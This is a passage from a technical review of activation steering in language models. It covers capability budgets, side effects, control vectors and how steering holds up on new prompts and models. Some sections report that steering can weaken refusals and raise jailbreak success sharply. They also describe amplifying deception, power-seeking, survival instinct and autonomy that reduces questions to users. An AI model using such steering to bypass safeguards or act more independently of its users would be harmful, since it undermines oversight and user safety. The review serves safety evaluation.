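A developer can test many intervention strengths and reject those that do too much damage. In November 2026, Raj studied how well this works for contrastive activation addition on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. For each of seven behaviours, Raj looked for the strongest effect possible without losing more than 1, 3 or 5 percentage points of capability. The behaviours were sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility, survival instinct, preference for immediate reward, and coordination with other AI systems.

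The procedure has five steps:

1. Compute a direction for the behaviour at every layer from one part of the data.
2. Choose a layer using separate validation questions. Steer each layer at strengths of −1 and 1 and find the one where the results differ most. Then try strengths from −2 to 2 in the nine layers around it, and keep the layer with the largest combined gain in both directions.
3. At that layer, measure how each strength changes accuracy on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag. For each benchmark, take the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change, and keep the worst of the three values.
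4. Discard every strength whose worst value exceeds the permitted loss. Of those left, choose the one with the largest behavioural gain, or zero if no steering helps within the budget.
5. Freeze the layer and strength, and test them on new behavioural questions and new benchmark questions.

If C(α) is the worst value from step 3 and ε (epsilon) is the budget, a strength α is allowed when C(α) ≥ −ε. Suppose that strengths of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 increase a behaviour by 5, 9 and 12 points, with worst values of −0.8, −2.4 and −4.1 points. The selected strength is then 0.5 for the 1-point budget, 1 for the 3-point budget and 1.5 for the 5-point budget.

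Trying many settings makes it likely that some look good by luck. A fresh test of the chosen setting shows whether the result was real, provided that nobody changes the setting afterwards.

The gains in behaviour carried over to new questions almost unchanged. Steering changed the probability of the target answer by an average of 12.5 percentage points on the validation questions and 12.4 on the new ones. The rank correlation between the two sets of gains was 0.945, where 1 would mean an identical order.

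Capability was harder to preserve. Testing four models on seven behaviours in two directions gave 56 combinations for each budget. A setting passed if its behavioural gain was clearly above zero and its losses on all three benchmarks stayed within the budget, again judged by the lower end of the confidence interval.

| Budget (percentage points) | Combinations where steering was chosen | Passed both tests | Share |
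|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 of 56 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 | 55 of 56 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 | 56 of 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

At the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 settings kept their effect on behaviour, but only 9 passed the capability test. Raising the budget to 3 points made far more settings usable, and raising it again to 5 added few more.

The pass rate at 1 point is low partly because a test can be too small to rule out a loss of that size, even when there is none. Suppose that steering changes 5% of a model's answers to 1,500 questions, half from wrong to right and half from right to wrong. Overall accuracy stays the same, but the confidence interval for the change runs from about −1.1 to 1.1 points, so the setting fails.

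### What the budget did not protect

Raj then tested the settings chosen with the 3-point budget on tasks that weren't used to choose them. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by an average of 10.24 points, more than three times the budget. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6%, meaning the model gave the correct next token a probability about 6% lower on average. Perplexity tended to rise more when steering was stronger relative to the size of the activations (a rank correlation of 0.82).

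The GSM8K result is less certain for any single condition. Only 14 of the 56 conditions had a confidence interval entirely below zero, and the other 42 intervals included zero. The test had 64 questions, so a fall of 10 points means six or seven more wrong answers, which can happen by chance. The average across conditions is more reliable, but all conditions used the same questions, so an unlucky selection would affect them all.

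These losses show why a good score on a single benchmark such as MMLU is a poor guarantee that steering has preserved capability. Of the three protected benchmarks, the one that limited steering strength was often MMLU for Llama 3.1 but often HellaSwag for the other three models. All three benchmarks are also multiple choice, so the model never has to write anything. Small losses accumulate over the several steps of a maths problem. If steering lowers the chance of getting each step right from 99% to 97%, the chance of completing ten steps falls from 90% to 74%.

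How a benchmark is run also matters. In the persona experiments by Izawa and colleagues, MMLU scores barely changed while the quality of the generated text collapsed. When Sprejer and colleagues had the steered model write out its reasoning, its MMLU accuracy fell sharply. The experiments used different steering methods, so the comparison isn't exact, but a developer whose users will read long answers should test long answers.

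Raj also checked whether the behavioural effects survived a change of topic, by testing sycophancy directions built from questions about language research on political questions, and vice versa. The effect was in the intended direction in 14 of 16 conditions. The nine conditions with a clear gain on their original topic kept a median of 46.5% of that gain, but results varied widely. The gain more than doubled in two of the nine and reversed in another. Steering for or against hallucination transferred better to multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, with a clear effect in the intended direction in 7 of 8 conditions.

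The results for free text were different. The models answered 24 prompts for each of three behaviours, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored each answer from 0 to 4 with no information about which model or setting had produced it.

| Behaviour | Steered against it | No steering | Steered towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

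Steering raised and lowered sycophancy as intended. Steering against refusal reduced refusals, but steering towards it did not increase them. Hallucination rose whichever way Raj steered, although the same settings had mostly worked on TruthfulQA. This may be because steering in either direction disturbs the model, which makes it more likely to invent things when it writes freely.

Before scoring the free text, Raj excluded the prompts with the worst failures, where Llama 3.1 kept writing until it reached a limit of 4,096 tokens. This happened on 7 of 24 prompts when steering against refusal and on 5 of 24 when steering towards hallucination. Nobody compared the judge's scores with human ratings.

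All of Raj's results come from one steering method and models with seven or eight billion weights. The 70B model tested by Sprejer and colleagues lost less accuracy than the 8B one, so Raj's figures may overstate the loss of accuracy in larger models. They are better evidence that a budget can miss important losses than of how large those losses will be with other methods or models.

### Is the effect more than disturbance?

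If steering disturbs a model in general, the disturbance might also explain some of the change in behaviour. Raj compared the real directions with three controls, using 20 control vectors of each kind for each of 109 settings:

- **Random vectors of equal length.** If these work as well, the size of the added vector explains the effect.
- **Shuffled labels.** Raj swapped the positive and negative answers in about half of the pairs at random and computed the direction again. If this works as well, the effect comes from the examples or the procedure, not from the behaviour they were meant to capture.
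- **Random vectors of equal KL divergence.** Raj adjusted their strength until they changed predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector did. If these work as well, general disturbance explains the effect.

The real directions changed the target behaviour by 12.4 points on average, while the averages for all three controls were close to zero. The size of the intervention or general disturbance alone therefore cannot explain most of the effect. Other directions might still work just as well.

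*SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) explains that matching KL divergence is a stricter test than matching length, because later layers are more sensitive to some directions than to others. Two vectors of equal length can therefore disturb the output by very different amounts. For small shifts, KL divergence is proportional to the model's sensitivity to the direction times the square of the strength. If the model is four times as sensitive to one vector as to another, the second needs twice the strength to produce the same KL divergence.

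*SteerCheck* applied this test to a vector meant to reduce sycophancy in Qwen3-14B. Random vectors with equal KL divergence produced on average 26.5% of the real vector's effect, so about a quarter of that effect may come from general disturbance. This is more than Raj found, but it fits the earlier result that random vectors lowered sycophancy in Qwen 3 32B. The size of the problem probably depends on the model and the behaviour. Vectors that pointed only partly in the right direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.3, achieved 73% of the effect.

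Shuffled labels are an imperfect control. The differences between paired answers often lie mostly along one axis, and swapping a pair's labels reverses the sign of its difference but doesn't change the axis. The average of the shuffled differences can therefore still point along the original direction or directly against it. In Qwen3-14B, a quarter of the 320 shuffled vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real one. Four had a larger effect than the real vector, and all four had similarities above 0.8.

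In Raj's results, the real direction beat almost all the random vectors of equal length in 105 of 109 settings, but it beat almost all the shuffled vectors in only 79. This is probably because some individual shuffled vectors still work well, even though those that point with and against the real direction cancel out in the average. Failing to beat the shuffled vectors is therefore weak evidence that a direction is meaningless.

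Even a direction that passes these controls can capture the wrong behaviour. *SteerCheck* tested the anti-sycophancy vectors for Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 64 facts, once with a user who stated the wrong answer and once with a user who stated the right one. When the user was wrong, steering favoured the correct answer in all four combinations of model and scoring method. In three of them, it also made the model less accurate when the user was right, which suggests that the vector partly made the model oppose the user.

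Human raters of the written answers found that DeepSeek gave the correct fact 17 percentage points more often when the user was wrong, with no loss when the user was right. Qwen hardly changed, even though the only case to pass the probability test was one of Qwen's. A vector's effect on the probabilities of fixed answers was therefore a poor guide to what either model would write.

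## Which other behaviours change, and can this be predicted?

Steering one behaviour usually changes many others, and often makes answers more or less elaborate. Researchers can partly predict whether another behaviour will become stronger or weaker, but they are worse at predicting by how much, and their predictions are poor for behaviours related to safety.

### Measuring every side effect

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected all the others. The behaviours included empathy, humour, initiative, security-conscious coding and strictness in refusing requests. They tested Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B, and computed a difference in means for each behaviour from about 50 pairs of prompts.

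A side effect appears only if the prompt gives it an occasion. For example, a request to fix a bug reveals little about a model's empathy. The researchers therefore used six sets of 16 prompts, among them coding tasks, messages from upset users and requests on the border of harmful. They generated four answers to each prompt at each of five strengths:

67 directions × 96 prompts × 5 strengths × 4 answers = 128,640

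That roughly matches the 128,000 texts per model they report. Another model, Gemma 4 31B, scored every text on all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4.

For each pair of behaviours, the researchers fitted a straight line to show how the score for one changed with the strength of steering for the other. They then calculated

side effect = slope of the line × width of the range of strengths

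Suppose the empathy score rises by 2 points per unit of strength, and strengths run from −0.05 to 0.05, a range of 0.1. The side effect on empathy is then 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 points. The researchers limited each range to strengths at which the text stayed coherent, so incoherent text should explain little of what they found.

Some directions failed to change even their own behaviour reliably. The table covers side effects of the directions that worked, on all 67 behaviours.

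| | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions that worked | 52 | 52 | 47 |
| Pairs with a significant side effect | 33% | 49% | 50% |
| Average number of side effects per direction | 22 | 32 | 33 |
| Median size of a significant side effect (points) | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Share of these larger than half a point | 7% | 23% | 22% |

A change of 0.2 points is modest, but in a small control test, steering in random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. Some side effects were much larger than the median. For example, steering Gemma 3 4B towards clear explanations of policy raised its score for initiative by 1.09 points. On the same model, steering initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent changed only 9.

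The measurements are fairly repeatable. When the researchers rebuilt the matrix of side effects from each half of the prompts, the two versions had a rank correlation of 0.73 to 0.86. A second AI judge agreed closely with the first. Human ratings provide weaker support: one of the researchers rated answers for 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, and agreed with the judge well enough to meet the study's standard on only four.

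### Elaboration against terseness

The side effects follow a few common patterns, one of which explained about 64% of their variation in all three models. This pattern ranges from short, punchy answers to answers that show more initiative, give more examples and build up explanations in steps. On Gemma 3 4B, steering towards solving a customer's problem raised the use of examples by 1.04 points, while steering towards minimal answers lowered it by 0.92.

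Steering itself seems to produce most of this pattern of side effects. Ong and colleagues found little support for the alternative explanation that the judge gives long answers higher scores for everything. In the judge's scores for unsteered text, the strongest pattern explained only about 9 to 10% of the variation. Differences in length explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the pattern of side effects remained after the researchers adjusted the scores for length.

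A developer could use this pattern by first checking whether a new vector makes answers longer, shorter or more forward. That check would miss many side effects, because about half of the significant ones came mostly from something other than this pattern. This is a particular problem for safety on the Gemma models, where most of the side effects on core safety behaviours lay outside the pattern. On Qwen, most lay within it.

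Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, steered Qwen 3.5 35B while it acted as an agent that could search the web, run code, work with files or ask the user for help. Yap computed vectors for autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, attitude to risk, and deference. All five mainly moved the model along one axis, between deferring to the user and acting independently.

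Steering towards autonomy cut the average number of questions to the user from 1.04 to 0.12 per task and raised the number of other tool calls from 0.30 to 2.10. Steering towards deference also reduced questions and increased independent action, although it would be expected to do the opposite. The evidence for a single axis is weaker than it looks, because nearly all of Yap's measures count either questions to the user or other tool calls, and so are bound to detect this axis more easily than any other.

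### Why similar directions are a poor guide

To predict whether steering behaviour A will affect behaviour B, a developer might start with the cosine similarity of their directions. If steering worked only through simple projections, a similarity near zero would mean that steering A does not affect B, and a positive similarity would mean that strengthening A also strengthens B.

The difficulty is that cosine similarity is symmetric:

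cos(A, B) = cos(B, A)

A measure that gives one number for each pair of behaviours cannot capture both side effects, A on B and B on A, when they differ. Among pairs in which both effects were significant, Ong and colleagues found that the effects had opposite signs in 18 to 26%, depending on the model. On Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A plausible reason is that a thorough answer has more room for caveats, but an answer full of caveats covers fewer points.

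Suppose that the first effect is +0.3 and the second is −0.3. A single prediction for the pair gets the sign of one effect wrong if it is nonzero, and misses both effects if it is zero. Any measure that treats the two directions interchangeably has this problem.

Noise alone does not explain these opposite effects. A stricter test, which required both signs to hold up, confirmed all 39 such pairs on Gemma 3 4B, 89 of the 90 it could check on Gemma 3 12B, and 46 of 53 on Qwen.

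Cosine similarity also predicted side effects poorly overall. For behaviours left out when fitting the relationship, it explained 6% of the variation in side effects on Gemma 3 4B, 1% on Gemma 3 12B and 19% on Qwen. Of the several variants Ong and colleagues tried, the best for the Gemma models corrects for the directions in which activations vary most. It explained 22% and 23% of the variation on those models, but did worse than plain cosine similarity on Qwen. A developer would have to measure the side effects first to know which variant to use.

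Two vectors with low similarity can still change the same behaviour. Yap's vectors for tool use and attitude to risk were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of −0.017, yet both made the model ask the user fewer questions. Only the tool-use vector replaced those questions with other actions.

*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) recommends making steering vectors perpendicular when steering several traits at once, but found that some interference remained. Warmth and sycophancy were hard to separate because the examples meant to show one trait often showed both, and few were warm without being sycophantic. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), however, making all the personality directions perpendicular weakened the steering substantially, so the researchers did this only for pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.5.

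The similarity between two traits' vectors can sometimes help predict side effects. *PERSONA* (2026) tested "nervous" and "careless", whose vectors had a correlation of 0.60. Steering towards nervousness also made the model more careless, as the correlation suggested, but this side effect was only 18% as large as the main effect. The small side effect is encouraging for developers who want to steer personality, though the result covers only one pair of traits.

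### Forecasting from unsteered text

The intended effect of a steering vector is easier to predict than its side effects. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), a measure of how well a concept lines up with the model's output correlated at 0.86 to 0.90 with the effect of steering on a target word's probability. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) used the arrangement of sparse autoencoder features to predict how easily each feature could change refusals, but left side effects to future work.

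Measuring side effects directly is expensive. By Ong and colleagues' figures, generating and scoring the texts for all six prompt sets takes about 180 to 210 hours of graphics processor time per model. They therefore developed a forecast that needs only ordinary, unsteered text:

1. Collect between about 1,300 and 2,000 answers from the unsteered model, and have the judge score them for all 67 behaviours.
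2. Record the activations at the injection layer, where steering would add its vector, and at a readout layer four or five layers later.
3. For each behaviour j, train a linear probe rⱼ to predict the judge's score from the readout activation.
4. Fit a matrix W that predicts the readout activation from the injection activation.
5. For a steering direction v, calculate how W changes it on the way to the readout layer, and compare the result with each probe.

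The last step is a dot product:

forecast for behaviour j = (Wv)·rⱼ

Steering should strengthen behaviour j if the result is positive and weaken it if the result is negative. Unlike cosine similarity, this formula can give different results for the effect of behaviour A on B and the effect of B on A, because each behaviour has one vector for causing it and another for detecting it.

As an invented example in two dimensions, suppose W turns the thoroughness direction into (1, 0.5) and the uncertainty direction into (0.2, 1). The probe for thoroughness is (0.9, −0.6) and the probe for uncertainty is (0.1, 0.8).

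- Effect of thoroughness on uncertainty: 1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5
- Effect of uncertainty on thoroughness: 0.2 × 0.9 + 1 × (−0.6) = −0.42

To test the method, Ong and colleagues held out one behaviour at a time. They flagged the 10% of cases with the largest predicted changes and checked whether steering moved the behaviour in the predicted direction. It did in 68% of flagged cases on Gemma 3 4B, 78% on Gemma 3 12B and 71% on Qwen. Always guessing the more common direction would have been right 50 to 58% of the time.

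The forecast's advantage over cosine similarity is less clear. On the cases that it flagged itself, plain cosine similarity got the sign right 66 to 75% of the time, and the difference between the two methods was too small to rule out chance. This is consistent with the results on asymmetry, because around three quarters or more of the pairs with two significant effects still had the same sign both ways. The forecast has wider coverage because it needs only a probe for the affected behaviour, while cosine similarity needs a working steering direction for it.

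The forecast ranked the side effects of a given vector better than cosine similarity did. Its rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity. But repeating the measurement would give a correlation of about 0.8 to 0.9, so the forecast misses most of the predictable variation. These figures cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes could recognise well. Across all 67 behaviours, the correlation was 0.16 to 0.30.

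### What the forecast cannot do

The method doesn't predict by how many points a score will change, and it is poor at finding the largest changes. It flagged a tenth of cases, which contained only 18 to 23% of the largest side effects.

The size of a side effect depends more on the behaviour affected, which explained 34 to 49% of the variation, than on the behaviour steered, which explained 5 to 15%. Some behaviours shift under almost any steering. Ranking behaviours by how much they usually shift therefore identified large effects better than the forecast did. Of the five behaviours ranked highest, 42 to 54% had effects among the largest tenth, compared with 25 to 34% for the forecast. But a developer can compile such a ranking only by running steering experiments on the model.

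The forecast is also weak for safety behaviours. Across ten of them, its correlation with the measured effects was 0.11 on Gemma 3 4B and 0.07 on Qwen, lower than that of the ranking by usual sensitivity. Ong and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error to the probes, because replacing the predicted change in activations with the change measured during steering helped only modestly.

The forecast seems most useful for deciding what to test first. It could also help a developer choose between vectors, because the length of Wv correlated with a vector's total side effects (correlations of 0.51 to 0.79). On Gemma 3 4B, though, this link may partly reflect differences in steering strength. A forecast of little change is never good evidence that a behaviour will be unaffected.

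### Shifts in social behaviour, morality and politics

Developers who steer a model to make it safer also need to know how this affects its other safety properties. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) tested five steering methods on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, using 18 datasets. They steered against two kinds of bias and two kinds of hallucination (contradicting a text supplied by the user and making unsupported claims). They also suppressed refusals to test how robust the models' safety training was.

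Their measure of success is effectiveness, the share of the possible improvement that steering achieves. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the researchers average over the datasets for the target:

effectiveness = average of (steered score − original score) / (1 − original score)

If steering raises a score from 0.6 to 0.8, it closes half of the gap to a perfect score, so its effectiveness is 0.5. Entanglement measures how much everything else changes:

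entanglement = square root of the average of (steered score − original score)²

Entanglement is the root mean square of the score changes across the datasets for all other properties. If there are three such datasets and their scores change by 0.02, −0.10 and 0.04, the squares are 0.0004, 0.01 and 0.0016. Their average is 0.004, and its square root is 0.063. Squaring prevents rises and falls from cancelling out, but it also counts an improvement as much as a loss of the same size. High entanglement therefore shows that the model has changed, but the separate scores are needed to tell whether it got worse.

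Social behaviour and normative judgement changed most, whatever the target. Social behaviour covers sycophancy, favouring certain brands, claiming human traits and prolonging conversations. Normative judgement covers answers to moral dilemmas and political questions. Entanglement for these groups exceeded 10% on Llama and reached about 5% on the other two models. The largest individual losses were 76% for a social behaviour and 26% for commonsense morality.

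Reasoning changed by less than 2%. However, the researchers had rejected settings that changed the model's predictions too much on ordinary instructions, and they limited answers to 64 tokens with no written reasoning, which makes any loss of capability harder to detect.

When Gemma and Llama were steered to contradict supplied texts less often, Gemma's political answers moved to the left and Llama's to the right. Across the hallucination experiments, political shifts ranged from 25% to the right to 28% to the left, relative to each model's starting point. Nothing about the target behaviour suggests a political side effect, and a developer who had tested only one of these models would have wrongly expected the other to shift the same way.

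Other side effects also depended on the model. Suppressing refusals made Llama much more biased and less moral, but had negligible effects on Qwen's bias and morality. Side effects depended on the steering method too. Two methods reduced unsupported claims on Llama, but one reduced contradictions while the other increased them. Siu and colleagues suggest that superposition may be a cause, since features that share the same space are hard to move separately, but they did not test this. For now, measured side effects are a reliable guide only for the model, method and target tested.

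### Effects on refusals

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) measured whether steering a model's traits also affected how often it gave harmful answers. They used contrastive activation addition to steer six models with 3 to 32 billion weights towards or away from traits such as openness and sycophancy. They are a different group from the developers of Inference-Time Intervention.

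Steering raised the success rate of simple jailbreaks by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50, depending on the trait. Without a jailbreak in the prompt, the changes were usually below 15 points. Within the Qwen family, larger models tended to change more. Again, the names of the traits did not reliably predict the effects of steering. Steering towards sycophancy generally produced more harmful answers, as one might expect, but steering towards coordination with other AI systems produced fewer.

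One steering vector that made jailbreaks less successful also made the model refuse far more harmless requests, so part of its apparent safety benefit came from refusing more requests overall. Steering along directions unrelated to safety can also weaken a model's refusals, and people with the access needed for steering can misuse it.

Two studies reached different results on whether a vector's cosine similarity to a refusal direction predicts its effect on safety. In their audit, Li, Fastowski and colleagues found that similarity explained at least 85% of the variation in how vectors affected jailbreaks in five of the six models, and that vectors closer to the refusal direction made those models safer. In the smallest model, similarity explained almost none of the variation. Ong and colleagues found no such link in their three models. The correlation between a vector's similarity to the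 refusal direction and its effect on refusals was slightly negative (−0.11 to −0.22), and the confidence intervals ruled out anything above 0.19.

Both groups tested Qwen2.5 7B, so the choice of model can't fully explain the disagreement. One likely reason is that the audit counted harmful answers to harmful requests, while Ong and colleagues scored strictness on six sets of prompts, most of them unrelated to harm. The number of vectors may matter too. Ong and colleagues compared about 50 per model, whereas the audit's published statistics imply only nine, and a few extreme vectors can produce a strong correlation in a group that small.

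The audit also contains evidence against relying on the check. When the researchers removed the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction, the vector's effect on harmful answers shrank by only about 15 to 25% in the five larger models. If this overlap were the main cause, most of the effect should have disappeared. The researchers suggest that refusal may involve several directions, or that later layers may restore the part they removed. In either case, a vector with little similarity to the refusal direction can still change refusals. Strong similarity is a good reason to investigate a vector, but refusals still need to be tested with the steering switched on when the similarity is weak.

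## Do they hold up on inputs and models they were not built for?

Steering usually still works when a prompt is reworded, though often with a weaker effect. But even on familiar kinds of input, it pushes some answers in the wrong direction, and a method that works on one model can fail on another. Adversarial prompts produce the most worrying results. In one set of experiments, steering that barely changed the results of ordinary safety tests made models much easier to jailbreak.

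Developers build an intervention on one set of inputs and then use it on others. The difference between the two, called distribution shift, can take four forms:

- new prompts for the same behaviour, such as a different system prompt
- a new format, such as free text when the vector came from multiple-choice questions
- a new or updated model
- adversarial prompts, which users write to get around a model's safeguards

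Even without any shift, steering does not affect all inputs alike.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were the first to study systematically how the effect of steering varies from one input to the next. They applied contrastive activation addition to Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, using 40 multiple-choice datasets that each covered one behaviour or belief. For every question, they measured how strongly the model favoured the answer that showed the behaviour:

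propensity = logit of the answer showing the behaviour − logit of the other answer

They repeated this at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. The slope is the steerability. A slope of 2 means each unit of strength raises the propensity by 2, and a negative slope means steering has the opposite of its intended effect.

Steerability varied widely within every dataset, and in several datasets almost half of the questions had a negative slope. For some behaviours, such as a preference for immediate rewards, the questions fell into two groups that steering affected very differently. All of these questions came from the same datasets as the training examples, so unfamiliar inputs can't explain the failures.

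To check whether they had steered at the wrong layer, the researchers repeated the search for the best layer on the datasets with the worst results. They almost always arrived at the layer they had already used.

The answer labels explain some of the variation. In many datasets, how well steering worked depended on whether the answer showing the behaviour was labelled A or B. Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels in the training examples, which should keep the letter out of the vector but does not ensure that the vector works equally well for both letters. The letter that worked better differed between datasets, so no single correction would fix them all. In other datasets the labels explained little, and most of the variation remains unexplained.

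### Why some behaviours steer more reliably

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the cause of unreliable steering in the activations used to build the vectors. They tested 36 datasets of the same kind on Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering pushed the model in the wrong direction on about a third of all test questions, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets.

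Changing the training prompts did not solve the problem. The researchers compared seven kinds of prompt, some of which added an instruction or five worked examples to bring out the behaviour more clearly. The resulting vectors often pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, yet they worked about equally well on average and tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. This suggests that the problem comes from how the model represents a behaviour, and not only from the training prompts.

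Two properties of the training activations did predict how reliably steering worked. One is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the steering vector and the activation differences for the individual pairs of answers. When it was high, steering had larger effects and shifted the model's answers the wrong way on fewer questions.

A made-up example with three inputs shows why agreement matters. Suppose the vector's effect on each input is the dot product of the vector and that input's own activation difference.

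| Input | Activation difference | Cosine similarity with the vector | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 3) | 0.8 | +8 |
| 2 | (4, −3) | 0.8 | +8 |
| 3 | (−2, 0) | −1 | −4 |
| Average | (2, 0), the steering vector | 0.2 | +4 |

The average effect is positive, although steering makes the results worse on a third of the inputs. In this simplified picture, the average over the training examples cannot be negative because it equals the squared length of the vector (here 2² = 4), so a positive average is weak evidence that the examples have anything in common. Real models do not match this picture exactly, and on the least steerable datasets some vectors had a negative average effect on new questions.

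The other predictor is how well the two kinds of answer separate along the steering direction. Braun measures this by projecting each activation onto that direction and computing

d′ = gap between the two averages / √(average of the two variances)

If the averages are 1 and −1 and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.5, then d′ = 2 / 0.5 = 4 and the groups hardly overlap. With a standard deviation of 2, d′ is 1 and they overlap heavily. Datasets with a high d′ were more steerable.

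Braun concludes that steering becomes unreliable when a single direction approximates the behaviour poorly. This fits the earlier finding of *Curveball Steering* that different clusters of inputs need different directions. Both predictors also take little extra compute, since they need only the activations that a developer has already recorded to build the vector. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) uses d′ to decide where to steer, and found that for most behaviours the layers with the highest d′ were at or near the best layer for steering.

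However, raising the agreement isn't enough to make a vector reliable. In Braun's experiments, training prompts with instructions or worked examples produced much higher agreement, but the vectors steered no better. This is probably because the same instruction appeared in every pair, so the differences agreed because of the shared instruction rather than the behaviour. Agreement seems useful for comparing behaviours under one prompt format, but much less useful for comparing formats. Braun also tested only one model, using multiple-choice questions.

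### Fifty behaviours compared

Differences between behaviours also appear when a model writes its own answers. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours and compared the results with those from a prompt telling the same model whom or what to imitate. GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how clearly it showed the behaviour. The table shows four of the five categories.

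| Category | Example | Steering | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | Extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment | Deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Social types | Pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

The fifth category, style and formatting, gave mixed results. Steering could produce double spacing, for example, but often did worse than a prompt at producing capital letters.

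Bas and Novak conclude that steering can strengthen a disposition but can't supply the knowledge needed to imitate a particular person. The poor scores for public figures support this, but the rest of the ranking may depend on the steering strengths chosen. When the researchers varied the strength, social types and formatting reached the highest scores and personality traits peaked lower, which is nearly the reverse of the order in the table.

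The scores also don't measure the quality of the text. Steered answers averaged 44.0 for relevance and 49.3 for coherence across all trials, compared with about 80 and 88 for prompted answers. The researchers only strengthened the behaviours, so their finding that hallucination and power-seeking are easy to amplify points to a risk of misuse but doesn't show that a developer could suppress them as easily.

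Bas and Novak, unlike Braun, found that separation between the positive and negative examples did not predict success (a correlation of −0.045). The two results are compatible, because Bas and Novak measured separation as the raw gap between the groups, without adjusting for their spread. In the example above, the raw gap is 2 in both cases, while d′ falls from 4 to 1. The studies also used different models and scoring methods, so the adjustment may not fully explain the difference in results.

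### When the prompt changes

A developer may build a vector with one system prompt and then sell access to the model to customers who write their own prompts. To imitate this, Tan and colleagues built vectors with a standard prompt and tested them after adding an instruction for or against the behaviour. For a dataset on whether the model believes humans are watching it, the added text said that they were or were not. In some tests, the system prompt encouraged the behaviour and the user's message discouraged it, or the reverse.

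Vectors that worked well under the original prompt usually worked under the new ones too. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. But the average effect shrank, especially on Qwen, and it shrank far more for a few behaviours than for the rest.

To measure the loss, the researchers compared each vector with one built for the new prompt:

relative steerability = steerability with the old vector / steerability with a new vector

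Suppose the old vector has a steerability of 0.6 under the new prompt, and a vector built for that prompt has a steerability of 0.8. The relative steerability is then 0.75, so reusing the old vector loses a quarter of the effect that the new one would have.

Vectors transferred somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is inconvenient because developers most want to steer a model when a prompt makes it behave unusually. But the correlations between the difference in behaviour and the relative steerability were weak (−0.26 and −0.46), so they are little help in predicting which vectors will fail.

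Adding a sentence to the prompt is also a mild shift, because the questions stay the same. Larger shifts seem to weaken the interventions more. As described earlier, Raj's sycophancy vectors typically lost more than half of their effect on a new topic, and truthfulness steering did not transfer reliably to other benchmarks.

### From multiple choice to free text

Much of the evidence on reliability comes from multiple-choice questions, because they are easy to score. Tan and colleagues justify this by citing earlier findings that the letter a model chooses generally matches what it writes. But in Raj's later experiments, the match held for sycophancy and not consistently for refusal or hallucination.

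A multiple-choice vector comes from activations at the answer letter, but in free text it is added while the model produces hundreds of tokens of other kinds. Some of the problems Tan and colleagues found may disappear in free text, which has no answer letters to favour, but new ones may appear.

A developer can avoid this shift by building the vector from free text. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) did this by removing the answer options from the questions and pairing each question with a written answer of either kind. GPT-4 then rated the steered responses. The difference in means gave the best results on most of the datasets and came second on the rest, much as it had on multiple choice. The basic method therefore works in both formats, but this is little evidence about vectors built in one format and used in the other.

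Vectors are harder to build from free text because, as *Sweep Less, Steer More* points out, a long answer has no single token at which to record the activation. Scoring is also harder, because strong steering often produces garbled text, which an AI judge may count as hallucination even though the steering has failed. Scoring text quality separately helps to catch this.

How well a steering vector transfers depends on the kind of writing as well as the format. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) found that a vector transfers between tasks more easily when the trait fits naturally into the new task. It also found that combining more traits made steering less effective and the text less coherent, and that the strength might need retuning each time. Developers who use vectors only to monitor a model face the same limits, because a direction that detects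 a trait in familiar text may miss it in other text.

### Other models

Some behaviours are easier to steer than others regardless of the model. When Tan and colleagues ranked their datasets by steerability, the rankings for Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B had a correlation of 0.77, although the models differ in size, design and training data. The rankings for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 70B were also similar. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability depends mostly on the dataset.

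Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, found much larger differences between models. They tested three methods that earlier researchers had tried on only a few models:

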